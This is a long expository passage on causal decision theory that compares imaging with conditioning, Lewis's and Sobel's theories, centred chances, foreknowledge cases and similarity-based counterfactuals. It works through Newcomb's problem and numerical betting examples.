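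A small example in Leitgeb's *Imaging all the People* shows that conditioning does not commute. In it, two people whose opinions count equally are unsure what is in a fruit basket.

| Contents | First person | Second person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple and a banana | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| A pear | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| An apple | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Someone reliable now tells them that there is no banana in the basket. If they each condition on this before averaging, the first person's credence in an apple becomes 1/5 and the second's becomes 1/2, which average to 7/20. If they average first and then condition, their credence in an apple is 1/3.

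The discrepancy arises because conditioning divides by the credence each person had in the evidence, which was 5/6 for the first person and 2/3 for the second. Conditioning the average therefore reweights the two people by five to four, in favour of the one who had more credence in the evidence, and gives 5/9 × 1/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 1/3.

Now suppose the informant loves bananas and would have taken any that was there. The two people then learn from the message about a change to the basket, and Leitgeb argues that they should image. Removing the banana turns the first possibility into the third, so the first possibility's credence moves to the third. The credence in an apple becomes 1/3 for the first person and 2/3 for the second, which average to 1/2. Averaging first and then imaging also gives 1/2. Their average credence in an apple was 1/2 to begin with, and it should stay the same because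 taking a banana doesn't affect whether there is an apple. Leitgeb cites experiments by Baratgin and Politzer as evidence that people revise their beliefs roughly by imaging when they learn that a situation has changed.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure within a single agent. The agent's credence is an equal average of two opinions, one certain that the million is there and the other certain that it isn't. Imaging on one-boxing keeps the weights equal, whereas conditioning on it gives more weight to the first opinion, because one-boxing is much more probable under that opinion than under the second.

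Imaging and conditioning can still agree in a particular case. In the coin bet, the credence in heads conditional on accepting is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, the same as the imaged credence. They agree because the imaging function's even split matches the ratio of the agent's credences in the two accepting worlds. Suppose a second agent gives 0.15 to accepting and heads, 0.05 to accepting and tails, and 0.8 to declining. Its credence in heads conditional on accepting is 0.75, but the same imaging function gives 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.55. An imaging function with fixed shares can match conditioning only for agents whose credences in the accepting worlds have the same ratio as those shares.

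According to *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions* (2000), Lewis, Gärdenfors and others showed that imaging and ordinary conditioning coincide only in the most trivial models of belief revision. The paper proves, however, that imaging on A always has the same effect as conditioning on some proposition that entails A, if we use Popper functions, which define probabilities conditional even on propositions with probability zero. This result holds for any revision method that meets certain minimal requirements, so it reveals little about imaging in particular.

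### The decision rule and Sobel's tendencies

Once the agent has an imaging function, the decision rule is short. It should choose the option with the highest expected value under imaged credence:

U(A) = Σ C_A(v) × V(v), summing over all worlds v.

Rabinowicz writes out the imaged credence in full, which allows a second reading:

U(A) = Σ C(w) × [Σ I(w, A, v) × V(v)], where the outer sum is over w and the inner sum is over v.

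The inner sum is the utility of doing A at world w, which is the average value of the worlds that A might lead to from there. The outer sum averages these utilities, weighted by the agent's credence in each starting world. Howard Sobel and James Joyce built causal decision theories of this form, and Lewis's formula also fits it when the shares are calculated from his cells.

For Sobel, the shares are tendencies. The tendency at w of v, given A, is the chance that v would be the case if the agent did A, and this chance is a fact about w. In the coin bet, at the world where the agent declines, heads and tails each have a tendency of one half, given that the agent accepts. The even split is therefore right because the coin is fair, not because we lack a reason to favor one world over the other.

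Sobel defined conditionals in the same terms. "If A were the case, O would be" is true at w when the tendency towards O is 1, and "if A were the case, O could be" is true when the tendency is above zero. In the declining world, then, the coin could have landed heads and could have landed tails, but the claims that it would have landed heads and that it would have landed tails are both false.

It is less clear what imaging on accepting should do to worlds where the agent already accepts. Under strong centring, such a world keeps all of its credence. Under weak centring, it must keep some but may lose the rest. For example, a world where the agent accepts and the coin lands heads could lose credence to one where the agent accepts and the coin lands tails. The two conditions are equivalent under sharp imaging, because all of a world's credence must go to a single world, so a world that keeps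 some of its credence keeps all of it.

Rabinowicz reports that Sobel thought weak centring very plausible and sharp imaging highly implausible, and took no position on strong centring. Strong centring is attractive because there is a fact about how the coin lands when the agent accepts, but there may be no such fact when the agent declines. But strong centring treats true suppositions quite differently from false ones. Sobel was inclined to think that reasonable views would treat them alike, although his framework allows either treatment.

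The choice makes no difference to the first agent, whose imaged credence in heads is 0.5 either way. It does affect the second, who gives 0.15 to accepting and heads and 0.05 to accepting and tails. Suppose this agent knows that the coin is fair but has a hunch that it will land heads if tossed. Under strong centring, its imaged credence in heads is 0.55 and the bet is worth $3. If all three worlds have the same even tendencies, the hunch has no effect and the bet is worth nothing. The news value of accepting is $15.

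Rabinowicz defends a centred view, on which the chances that matter depend partly on what happens after the choice. Suppose an act turns out badly because of an event that had only a tiny chance of occurring. The act's utility was high if it depends on the chances at the time of the choice, but negative on the centred view, because the event did occur. The centred view seems closer to what people mean when they say an act did harm, though Rabinowicz concedes that the two views rarely recommend different choices.

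### Joyce's way of dividing the shares

The method can rely on tendencies only if there are facts about chances. Joyce's 1999 book relied on similarity instead. When several worlds where A is done tie for most similar to w, Joyce suggested dividing the agent's credence in w equally among them, because the agent's judgements of similarity don't depend on how likely it thinks those worlds are.

Joyce retracted this in *Causal reasoning and backtracking* (2009), saying of the passage, "I wish I had those lines back". When several A-worlds are tied as the nearest to w, the agent still has its old opinions about which of them are more likely, and it has learned nothing that would make it give them up. It should therefore divide the credence of w among those worlds in proportion to the credence it already gives them.

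To see the reason for the change, suppose instead that the second agent has no hunch but knows that the coin is biased three to one towards heads. That is why it gives 0.15 to accepting and heads and 0.05 to accepting and tails. Equal division moves 0.4 to each, so the imaged credence in heads is 0.55. Proportional division moves 0.6 to heads and 0.2 to tails, so the imaged credence in heads is 0.75, which is the actual chance. Equal division also depends on how finely we describe the worlds. If we split the heads world in two, according to which way up the coin's portrait lands, the coin lands heads in two of the three nearest worlds. The agent would then move two thirds of the 0.8 to heads, although nothing about the coin has changed.

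Proportional division ignores where the credences come from, so it still gives 0.75 if the coin is fair and the 0.15 and 0.05 come from a hunch. Whether this is a fault depends on whether an agent should ever bet on such hunches, which causal theorists dispute.

The new rule also falls outside Gärdenfors's theorem. Joyce points out that the proof works only if the shares don't depend on the agent's credence in the nearest worlds, and under his new rule they do. In general, then, his rule doesn't commute with averaging. It can also fail when the agent has no credence in the nearest worlds, because the shares are set in proportion to that credence. An agent who is certain that it will decline the bet can image on accepting with Sobel's tendencies or with equal shares, but not with Joyce's rule.

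Eva and Hartmann arrived at Joyce's version for a different reason. They found equal division intuitive, but wanted a rule that also covered evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain. When they extended imaging to such evidence in the standard way, someone who became slightly more confident in the premises of a valid argument could end up less confident in its conclusion. They proved that no choice of fixed shares avoids this, and found that Joyce's version can mitigate it. The problem doesn't affect the decision rule, because an agent evaluating an option supposes outright that it takes the option.

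### Why the partition no longer matters

Lewis's formula gives the wrong answer if the agent chooses the wrong cells. The imaging formula sums over individual worlds, so it needs no cells, but an agent may still want to group the worlds for convenience. It can do so in any way it likes. Imaged credence is an ordinary probability function, and the average of a quantity never depends on how we group the cases, as long as we weight each group by its probability and average within it by the same probabilities. For any partition into cells S,

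U(A) = Σ C_A(S) × V_A(S), summing over cells with positive imaged credence,

where V_A(S) is the average value of the worlds in S, weighted by their imaged credence.

The partition that wrecked Lewis's formula in Newcomb's problem divided the worlds by whether the prediction is correct. After imaging on two-boxing, w3 and w4 have a credence of 0.5 each. The prediction is correct at w4 and incorrect at w3, so

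U(two-box) = 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000 = $501,000.

For one-boxing, the same cells give 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0, or $500,000. Lewis's formula went wrong with these cells because it gave a correct prediction its original weight of 0.9. Imaging lowers that weight to 0.5 before the agent groups the worlds.

The agent still needs causal judgements, which are now built into the imaging function. Suppose the agent held fixed whether the prediction is correct, rather than the prediction itself. The nearest one-box world to w4 would then be w1, and the nearest to w3 would be w2. As with the backtracking conditionals, the agent would get exactly the news values and take one box.

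This second imaging function satisfies strong centring, commutes with averaging and yields a unique answer for every partition. The agent's credences and values are unchanged. They include its opinion about the predictor's reliability, but they don't determine whether the prediction or its correctness should stay fixed when the agent supposes that it chooses differently. Joyce's proportional rule doesn't determine this either, because it divides probability among the nearest worlds only once those worlds have been specified. If every one-box world counted as equally near to every world, his rule would be the same as conditioning. The agent has to supply the imaging function separately, whether from similarity between worlds, chances or some other source.

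## When the two methods agree and when they separate

Lewis thought that his theory and Sobel's gave the same advice in all but a few strange cases. His argument relied on a way of turning dependency hypotheses into an imaging function.

In Lewis's formula, each cell K contributes C(K) × V(A and K). A cell's credence is the total credence of its worlds, so we can divide its contribution among them. If K_w is the cell that contains world w, then

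U(A) = Σ C(w) × V(A and K_w), summing over all worlds w.

Writing out V(A and K_w) as an average over worlds gives

U(A) = Σ C(w) × [Σ C(v | A and K_w) × V(v)], where the outer sum is over w and the inner sum is over v.

This is the imaging formula, with C(v | A and K_w) in place of the share I(w, A, v). These conditional credences form an imaging function because, for any given w and A, they sum to 1 and are nonzero only for worlds v where the agent does A. The function divides w's credence among the worlds in w's own cell where the agent does A, in proportion to the credence those worlds already have. Rabinowicz calls it the dependency function.

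In Newcomb's problem, w3 shares a cell with only one one-box world, w1, so all of w3's credence goes to w1, as it did under sharp imaging. In the fair-coin bet, the agent has a credence of 0.1 in each accepting world and 0.8 in declining. All three worlds belong to one cell, so half of each world's credence goes to the accepting world with heads and half to the one with tails. Lewis's imaging function is only weakly centred here, because even the world where the agent accepts and the coin lands heads loses half of its credence to tails.

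Lewis's method doesn't generally commute with averaging, because its shares depend on the agent's credences, as they do under Joyce's revised rule. It does commute for people who use the same cells and whose credences inside each cell match the chances, because they all use the same shares.

### When the totals must be equal

Gallow proves that the two formulas give every option the same value under three conditions. First, there must always be a fact about what the chances would be if the agent took a given option. Second, the images must equal those chances. Third, the agent must have no information from the future, so that its credences conditional on an option and a cell equal the chances that the option and cell determine.

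If a cell K contains at least one world where the agent does A, then every world in K has the same image on A, namely the chances that A and K determine. These chances equal the agent's credences conditional on A and K, which assign 1 to K. So the chance of K is also 1, and imaging on A never moves credence out of a cell. K therefore keeps its original credence, C(K).

Since all the worlds in K have the same image, the whole of C(K) spreads over the A-worlds in the same proportions. A world v in K ends up with

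C_A(v) = C(K) × C(v | A and K).

Multiplying by V(v) and summing over the worlds in K gives C(K) × V(A and K), which is what K contributes to Lewis's total.

Joyce doubted that there are always definite chances. For example, he thought that nothing about the actual world makes any answer reasonable when we ask how likely it is that a child you never actually have would have grown up to be a dentist. Lewis had foreseen that his approach and Sobel's would differ if some worlds lacked definite chances, but wrote, "let us cross that bridge if we come to it". Gallow recounts that Joyce thought the issue should no longer be put off, and that he preferred Sobel's approach.

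The imaging formula still requires a number in such cases, but Joyce only set limits on it. Suppose someone deciding whether to throw a dart has a credence of 0.6 that the chance of a bullseye would be one half, and a credence of 0.4 that there is no fact about what the chance would be. The first possibility adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the imaged credence in a bullseye and 0.3 to that in a miss. On Joyce's view, the remaining 0.4 could be divided between them in any way, so the imaged credence in a bullseye could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

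Gallow suggests that the agent can choose a number in this range by averaging the chances at the worlds the throw might lead to. The agent weights each chance by its credence in that world given everything that would be true if it threw. Suppose the thrower thinks two angles are equally likely, one with a 0.8 chance of a bullseye and the other with a 0.3 chance. The average is 0.55, so the imaged credence is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.52. Lewis's formula has no counterpart to this step if the cells consist only of definite counterfactuals about chances.

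### The letters of 1982

To reduce Sobel's theory to his own, Lewis first grouped worlds into cells, with two worlds in the same cell just when they have the same tendencies for every option. He then identified the cells with dependency hypotheses and the tendencies with credences conditional on an option and a cell. Rabinowicz disputed the reduction in a 1982 paper. Lewis responded by letter, and Rabinowicz wrote back, but Lewis never answered.

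One objection was that tendencies concern everything, including what the agent doesn't care about. The tendencies at a world include whether opening a box would startle a pigeon outside, but a dependency hypothesis for an agent who cares only about money leaves this out. Sobel's cells are therefore smaller than Lewis's. Lewis granted this and distinguished practical dependency hypotheses, which cover what the agent cares about, from full ones, which cover everything. He said he could have used full ones throughout. Dividing a practical hypothesis into full ones leaves the value of each option unchanged, because the practical one already covers every dependence that matters to the agent. Rabinowicz agreed that he should have noticed this.

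A more serious problem is that a tendency cell K may contain no world where the agent does A. It can still make sense to ask what A would lead to from a world in K, which is all Sobel's formula requires. But Lewis's formula requires credences conditional on A and K together, and these are undefined when no world is in both. His advice to avoid certainty doesn't help, because there is no such world to which the agent could give positive credence.

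Rabinowicz proved that if tendencies are strongly centred and a cell contains an A-world, then every tendency given A in that cell is 1 or 0. This is a serious drawback of assuming that every cell that matters contains an A-world. One could defend that assumption by arguing that if A is really an option, the agent must be able to do A at every world it takes seriously.

To prove this, let u be an A-world in the cell. By strong centring, u keeps all of its credence when the agent images on A. Every other world in the cell has the same tendencies as u, so it must also send all of its credence to u. No world in the cell can therefore divide its credence between two A-worlds, even though general imaging was introduced to allow such divisions.

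In the coin bet, strong centring means that the accept-and-heads and accept-and-tails worlds each keep all their credence, while the declining world splits its credence evenly between them. Each of the three worlds has a different set of tendencies, so each forms its own cell. The declining world's cell then contains no world where the agent accepts, so Lewis's formula can't evaluate the bet.

Lewis replied that he accepted strong centring for counterfactuals but not for tendencies. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin, and it will land heads. For Lewis, the conditional "if someone tossed the coin, it would land heads" is true because both its parts are true. But if tendencies are chances in the ordinary sense, the coin's tendency to land heads is still one half. Lewis therefore rejected Sobel's definition of "would" conditionals, on which they are true just when the tendency is 1.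 Since his own imaging function was only weakly centred in such cases, the theorem didn't apply to it.

In 2009, Rabinowicz wrote that the problem remained. Sobel had allowed that it might be reasonable to have strongly centred tendencies that are not all 1 or 0. That position is incoherent under Lewis's reduction, which looks like a good reason to reject the reduction. The incoherence shows that Sobel's theory is more general than Lewis's, but it doesn't show that Lewis's theory is a bad guide to action unless agents should use strongly centred tendencies.

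### Centred chances

Rabinowicz argued in his reply to Lewis that the chances used in decisions are strongly centred. He credited the idea to Sobel, who had been neutral about it in his earlier manuscript but favoured it for decisions by 1982. Both distinguished ordinary chances, which are only weakly centred, from centred chances, which also take account of what happens after the choice.

The argument starts from a kind of act-utilitarianism that judges acts by all the facts, including how chancy events turn out. Suppose someone accepts a bet on heads at five to one and loses. On this view, he acted wrongly because he lost, and better odds would not have changed that. If the act's utility is an average of the possible results weighted by their chances, the relevant chance of losing must have been 1, even though the coin was fair. Expected utility is the agent's expectation of this utility,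 so Rabinowicz concluded that it should use these centred chances too. Someone who thinks it can be right to accept a good bet even if it loses will reject this form of act-utilitarianism.

Centred chance is hard to define exactly. Sobel suggested that if the agent does A, the centred chance of a result given A is 1 if the result occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent doesn't do A, the centred chance is the ordinary chance. Rabinowicz thought this was wrong when the relevant chance event happens whatever the agent does. Suppose someone declines a bet on heads, and the coin is tossed anyway and lands heads. He would have won if he had accepted, so the centred chance of winning given that he accepts should be 1.

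The centred chance can also lie between 0 and 1 but differ from the ordinary chance. Rabinowicz imagined a bet that wins if two coins land the same way up. Someone will toss the first coin, which is fair, whatever the agent does, but will toss the second, which has a 1/3 chance of heads, only if the agent bets. The ordinary chance of winning is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. But if the agent declines and the fair coin lands heads, the bet would have won only if the second coin had also landed heads, so the centred chance of winning is 1/3.

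Rabinowicz later defined the centred chance as the ordinary chance "at the end of time", meaning the limit it approaches as events unfold. Staffan Angere gave him a counterexample. If someone tosses a fair coin infinitely often, the chance of at least one head is 1 at every stage, so the limit is 1. But the coin could land tails every time, and then the centred chance should be 0. Rabinowicz had no solution, though he thought the idea was clear enough to use without an exact definition.

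Centred chances would let Lewis restore the link between tendencies and counterfactuals that he had given up. But they also make an act's utility depend on whether the agent performs it. Suppose someone can pay 1 unit for a chance to win 5 if a fair coin lands heads, and nobody will toss the coin unless he bets. If he bets and loses, the utility of betting is −1, so betting was wrong. If he had declined, the utility of betting would have been 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × (−1) = 1.5, so betting would have been right.

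This violates normative invariance, the principle that whether an act is right doesn't depend on whether the agent performs it. Without that principle, an agent might have to know what it will do before it can find out what it ought to do. Rabinowicz found this worrying, but was reassured that *expected* utility doesn't vary with what the agent actually does. It can still vary with what the agent thinks it will do.

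### A hunch about a fair coin

Centred and uncentred tendencies gave different values for the $30 bet when the agent had a hunch that a fair coin would land heads. Lewis's formula gives a third value. The table shows the share of each world's credence that goes to heads when the agent supposes that it accepts the bet.

| World | Credence | Lewis's formula | Uncentred tendencies | Centred chances |
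|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts, heads | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accepts, tails | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Declines | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Resulting credence in heads** | | **0.75** | **0.5** | **0.55** |
| **Value of the bet** | | **$15** | **$0** | **$3** |

The agent is sure about the chances, so it has only one dependency hypothesis. Lewis's formula therefore uses the agent's credence in heads conditional on accepting, 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, and gives the news value of the bet.

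These differences can change the decision. If taking part cost $2, the agent should accept according to Lewis's formula and the centred version, but not the uncentred one. If it cost $5, the agent should accept only according to Lewis's formula. The centred value also depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to accept. Suppose it keeps the same hunch but has a credence of 0.8 in accepting, split into 0.6 for accepting with heads and 0.2 for accepting with tails. The centred version then gives a credence in heads of 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the bet is worth $12.

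Without the hunch, all three methods give 0.5. Rabinowicz expected centred and ordinary chances to have the same average in every normal case, meaning one where the agent doesn't claim foreknowledge of a chancy event.

Sobel suggested that someone might have such a hunch because they thought they were clairvoyant, or because an authority they trusted completely had told them the result. He left open whether these beliefs could be reasonable. In his 1982 paper, Rabinowicz argued that Lewis couldn't dismiss them as irrational, because Lewis wanted decision theory to advise people based on the beliefs they actually have.

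Lewis replied that he did not want to dismiss them. He thought that time travel and precognition were logically possible, and that the right evidence could convince a perfectly rational agent that they were real. He had set these cases aside because he didn't know what it would be rational to do in them. Rabinowicz then withdrew his claim that the two theories gave conflicting advice. The $15 in the table comes from using Lewis's formula in a case where he said not to use it.

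### Armour for someone who will survive

Lewis explained his doubts with an example. You are about to go into battle. If you spend all you have on armour, you will be much more likely to survive, but you will survive as a pauper. You also know that you will survive, because you have excellent reason to trust some news of the future. The news doesn't include whether you bought the armour. Should you buy it?

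Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" and that there were excellent reasons both ways. He thought even committed two-boxers might be puzzled, and that the appeal of keeping the money wasn't just the evidential mistake in another form. In the 1981 paper, he had called cases with foreknowledge "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

Rabinowicz first thought that you should obviously buy the armour, but changed his mind after working through the numbers. He valued survival at 100 and poverty at −10, and set the ordinary chance of survival at 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without it. An evidential theorist who is certain of surviving compares 90 for buying with 100 for not buying, and keeps the money. Lewis's formula would give the same answer if it applied. With uncentred tendencies, the news that you will survive makes no difference, so buying is worth 2/3 × 100 − 10 =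 56.7 and not buying is worth 33.3.

With centred chances, the answer depends on what you are going to do. If you are going to buy the armour, you will survive with it, but you might have died without it. If you aren't going to buy it, you will survive without it, but might have died with it.

| | If you will buy | If you will not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of buying | 90 | 56.7 |
| Utility of not buying | 33.3 | 100 |

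Let p be your credence that you will buy the armour. Buying has an expected utility of 90p + 56.7(1 − p), and not buying has 33.3p + 100(1 − p). Buying is therefore better only if p is greater than 13/30, or about 43%.

That is your credence after hearing the news. Since people who buy armour are more likely to survive, learning that you will survive should make you more confident that you will buy it. If your earlier credences matched the chances, your credence in buying only needed to be above 13/47, or about 28%, before you heard. Someone who started at 30% should move to about 46% and buy the armour, while someone who started at 25% should move to 40% and keep the money. These two people can have the same values and agree about everything else to do with the battle.

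Rabinowicz admitted that it seems very strange for the rationality of an act to depend on the agent's credence that it will perform the act. But he thought the cases themselves were strange, and pointed out that the same dependence arises in some decisions that involve no foreknowledge of chancy events. He wrote that if a decision theory must always ignore the agent's credences about its own options, Lewis was right that the theory doesn't apply to cases like the armour.

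Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, finds a tension between Lewis's views on foreknowledge and his causal decision theory. Lewis lets trustworthy news from the future override the chances when an agent forms its credences. Price argues that, in some decisions, this amounts to recommending the evidential theory. To resolve the tension, he extends a suggestion by Ned Hall. Hall would say that if someone has a reliable crystal ball, the chances themselves are weird, and Price says the same about causation. In the more supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, he thinks that the agent should take one box and that the causal theory recommends this too, once we understand causation correctly.

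Applied to the armour, this approach would presumably make the chance of survival 1 with or without it, so you should keep the money. But the case was hard because the armour would improve your chances, and this approach removes that feature. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow instead holds that foreknowledge poses no new problem for causal decision theory, and distinguishes the probability a result would have if you acted from its chance conditional on the act. Rabinowicz's table already contains such a difference. If you are going to buy the armour, you would certainly survive with it, even though the ordinary chance was only 2/3.

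Adam Bales also wrote about chance and foreknowledge in *The Pauper's Problem* (2016). Listwa's *The Faulty Signal Problem* (2018) cites him as arguing that Lewis's reply to Rabinowicz was inadequate. Listwa's own example involves no chance, so it doesn't depend on whether that reply was adequate.

### The Faulty Signal Problem

Bill has a remote control with two buttons, A and B, that sends a signal back in time. If the remote has short-circuited, it sends the B-signal whichever button he presses. He gives significant credence to three possible worlds.

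| World | Bill presses | Has the remote short-circuited? | Signal | If he pressed A | If he pressed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | A | No | A | u | w |
| w | B | Yes | B | x | w |
| x | A | Yes | B | x | w |

If Bill had pressed B at u, he would have been at w. But if he had pressed A at w, the remote would still have been faulty, so he would have been at x rather than back at u. Listwa calls this a counterfactual asymmetry. It makes sense if the B-signal causes the short circuit when it arrives in the past. If Bill had pressed B on a working remote, the signal would have made the remote faulty before he pressed it. If he had pressed A on a faulty remote, it would have sent another B-signal, so the fault would have remained.

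Sorting the worlds by their images puts w and x in the same cell, because their last two columns match. World u is in a different cell, which contains no world where Bill presses B. If it did, imaging on B would have to move that world's credence to w, as it does for u. But under strong centring, a world where Bill presses B keeps its own credence, so that world would have to be w, which is in the other cell.

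Suppose the A-signal earns Bill $10 and the B-signal earns him nothing. His credences are 0.5 in u, 0.4 in w and 0.1 in x. Under imaging, pressing A is worth 0.5 × $10 = $5 and pressing B is worth $0, so he should press A. Lewis's formula also gives $5 for pressing A, but it leaves the value of pressing B undefined, because it requires Bill to condition on pressing B in u's cell.

Lewis's earlier defences don't work here. Assuming open-mindedness doesn't help, because the missing world is impossible. There is a possible world where Bill presses B and the remote doesn't short-circuit, but it has different images from u, so it belongs to a third cell. Listwa argues that Popper functions don't help either, because they define probabilities conditional on possibilities with zero credence, not on impossibilities. Dividing the cells further doesn't help, because u is already alone in its cell.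 Lewis couldn't adopt weak centring as he did for the coin, because there is no chance process to justify it. He also couldn't rule out backward causation, because he believed it was possible.

The case also violates Lewis's requirement that the act not influence which cell is actual. At u, pressing B would put Bill in the other cell. Lewis thought a maximally specific hypothesis would already include any such influence. The hypothesis that holds at u does include it, since it specifies that pressing B would lead to w. But a different hypothesis holds at w, so Bill's choice still affects which hypothesis is true.

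The judgement that pressing A at w would lead to x is the most doubtful part of the example. One might think that if Bill had pressed A, there would have been no B-signal and no short circuit, so he would have been at u. Listwa rejects this as backtracking, because the agent should hold fixed everything that its act doesn't influence. This reply is less clearly right here than in Newcomb's problem, because if pressing B at u would cause the short circuit, it is odd to treat the short circuit at w as beyond Bill's influence.

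Changing this judgement doesn't rescue Lewis's formula, though, if Bill still gives some credence to x. World x would still lead to w if he pressed B, but w would now lead to u if he pressed A. So x and w would no longer have the same images, and x's cell would contain no B-world. Given sharp imaging, the same difficulty arises whenever two worlds where the agent does A would both lead to the same world if it did B. Without chance or backward causation, this would not normally happen, because whatever distinguished the two worlds before the act would still distinguish them if the agent did B.

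Listwa concludes more broadly that a genuinely causal decision theory requires imaging. On this view, Lewis's use of conditional credence treats the agent as a producer of evidence, as evidential decision theory does, whereas imaging treats the agent as supposing that it acts and asking what would follow. *Supposition and Choice* makes a similar distinction, in which conditioning gives the evidential theory and imaging gives the causal one.

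Lewis's formula conditions inside each cell, but it is also a case of imaging wherever it gives an answer. Conditioning inside a cell is harmless when the cell already settles everything that the act is evidence about but doesn't influence. The signal case shows that some coherent imaging functions don't come from any set of suitable cells, and an agent with one of those functions needs the imaging formula. But an agent that uses Lewis's cells in an ordinary case isn't necessarily reasoning evidentially.

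Listwa has another argument that doesn't need time travel. People often look back on a decision and ask whether another option would have been better, even though they are certain which one they took. Their credence in the other option is zero, so Lewis's formula gives it no value. Lewis could answer that nobody should be absolutely certain, even about their own past acts. But people can wonder whether they should have taken a different job without doubting which job they took.

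## What fixes the counterfactual facts: similarity, chance and causal graphs

Someone who wonders what would have happened if they had taken the other job has to judge which parts of their life would have been the same. They would have had the same training, but they might have lived in a different city. Lewis's formula and the imaging formula both rely on such judgements, and neither explains what makes a judgement right. The three main answers appeal to similarity between worlds, to objective chance, and to the structure of cause and effect.

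### Small miracles

Lewis considered a simple recipe for counterfactuals about a particular time. It keeps the actual past up to shortly before the act, changes only what must change for the agent to act differently, and lets events unfold from there according to the actual laws. He thought this worked in most cases, but it doesn't cover suppositions about no particular time, such as kangaroos having no tails. It also makes the past independent of the present by definition, so it rules out time travel without argument. Lewis wanted that independence to follow from a general account of similarity.

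Kit Fine argued that the similarity theory gives the wrong results. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world where he presses it and the signal fails to arrive is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so the theory seems to imply that the holocaust would not have happened.

Lewis replied that the theory doesn't have to use our everyday sense of similarity, and he used Nixon's case to work out which sense it needs. He assumed that the laws are deterministic, so two worlds that obey them perfectly are exactly alike either always or never. He compared four worlds where Nixon presses the button. In the first, history matches ours until shortly beforehand, when a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain. He presses the button and the missiles launch. Lewis called the firing a small miracle because it breaks the laws of the actual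 world. The second world has no miracle, so its past differs from ours all the way back. In the third, another small miracle stops the signal, but Nixon's fingerprints, his memories and a slightly warm wire remain. In the fourth, a vast miracle removes every trace, and the future matches ours exactly.

People have the first world in mind when they say there would have been a holocaust. For it to count as the nearest, these things must matter, in decreasing order of importance:

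1. avoiding large, widespread violations of law
2. maximising the region of space and time that matches the actual world perfectly
3. avoiding even small, local violations of law
4. approximate similarity in particular facts, which counts for little or nothing.

Nothing in this ranking favours the past over the future. The past stays fixed because events in a world like ours leave so many traces. A small miracle can make a world diverge from actual history, but only a vast one could erase the traces and bring it back. Lewis accepted that counterfactual dependence would have no preferred direction in a world containing a single atom, where there are no traces to remove.

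In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent is at w1, where it takes one box and the million is there. If a few neurons fired differently just before the choice, it would take both boxes, but the predictor would already have made its prediction. The nearest two-box world is therefore w3. To reach w4, history would have to diverge from w1 before the prediction, which loses some perfect match without avoiding a larger miracle. The ranking is less decisive if the predictor scans the agent's brain just before the agent chooses. Lewis let the immediate past vary so that the supposed act could come about smoothly, and he hoped there was no definite way that past would have been different, but an agent facing this predictor would need to know how it would have been different.

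*Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000) raises the more general objection that in many ordinary cases, Lewis's ranking doesn't make the past independent of the present. It argues this from irreversible processes, such as an egg frying in a pan. If we change the state of the cooked egg very slightly and follow the laws backwards, we can arrive at a completely different past. A small miracle could then join a different past to the actual future, which Lewis thought would take a vast one. If this is right, causal theorists can still use the simple recipe, but they have to assume that the past is fixed instead of deriving it from the ranking.

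In *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the idea of a small miracle precise. They describe each possible state by a set of facts and a list of causal rules, and treat a small miracle as a minimal change to the list. In their example, pressing the third key makes a video game character jump, and nobody is pressing any key. If someone pressed the third key, either the rule would hold and the character would jump, or the rule would fail and the character would stay still. The first possibility preserves more rules and the second preserves more facts, so neither is nearer to the actual state. The character therefore *might* jump, but we can't conclude that it *would* unless we also suppose that the rule stays in force. A player deciding which key to press needs that extra supposition. Lewis avoids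 this tie by ranking some kinds of similarity above others.

### Chances at the moment of choice

Skyrms tried to avoid similarity altogether. Gallow reports his thesis that an agent's credence in "if I did A, O would happen" is its expectation of the chance of O, given A and the factors outside its influence. For cells k that specify those factors, this gives

C(A □→ O) = Σ C(k) × (the chance that A and k determine for O), summing over the cells k.

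In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a chance of 1 of yielding $1,000,000 if the million is there and 0 if it isn't, so the agent's credence that one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 is again 0.5. For an untossed fair coin, the same formula gives a credence of 0.5 that it would have landed heads, without requiring a fact about how it would have landed.

It matters when we take the chances. Before the being makes its prediction, the chance that the million will be there, conditional on the agent one-boxing, may well be 0.9. By the moment of choice, the prediction is in the past, so the chance that the being predicted one-boxing is either 1 or 0 whatever the agent does. Using chances at the moment of choice therefore holds the past fixed without miracles.

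The chance of an outcome conditional on an act doesn't hold fixed what is happening elsewhere at the same time. Suppose the choices of the two prisoners in a Prisoner's Dilemma are both still chancy, but the chances are perfectly correlated. Then the chance that the other prisoner cooperates, conditional on this one cooperating, is 1, although neither influences the other. Skyrms can get the causal answer by counting the other prisoner's choice among the factors outside this one's influence, but that requires a judgement about influence that can't be read off the chances.

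### Cutting the arrow into the act

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates the judgement with a watch. Learning that I own a Rolex is good evidence that I am rich, but bringing it about that I own one makes me poorer. A structural causal model puts such judgements into a form we can calculate with. It has a variable for each relevant feature of the situation, and an equation that gives each variable's value in terms of its direct causes. Further inputs, called background variables or error terms, stand for whatever the model leaves unexplained, and the agent has credences about their values. In the model's graph, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect.

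For Newcomb's problem, we can use the following equations:

- **Disposition:** the agent is disposed to take one box or both, with a credence of 0.5 in each.
- **Prediction:** the being predicts whatever the agent is disposed to do.
- **Act:** the agent does what it is disposed to do, unless it acts out of character, which has a credence of 0.1.
- **Payoff:** the agent gets $1,000,000 if the being predicted one box, plus $1,000 if it takes both.

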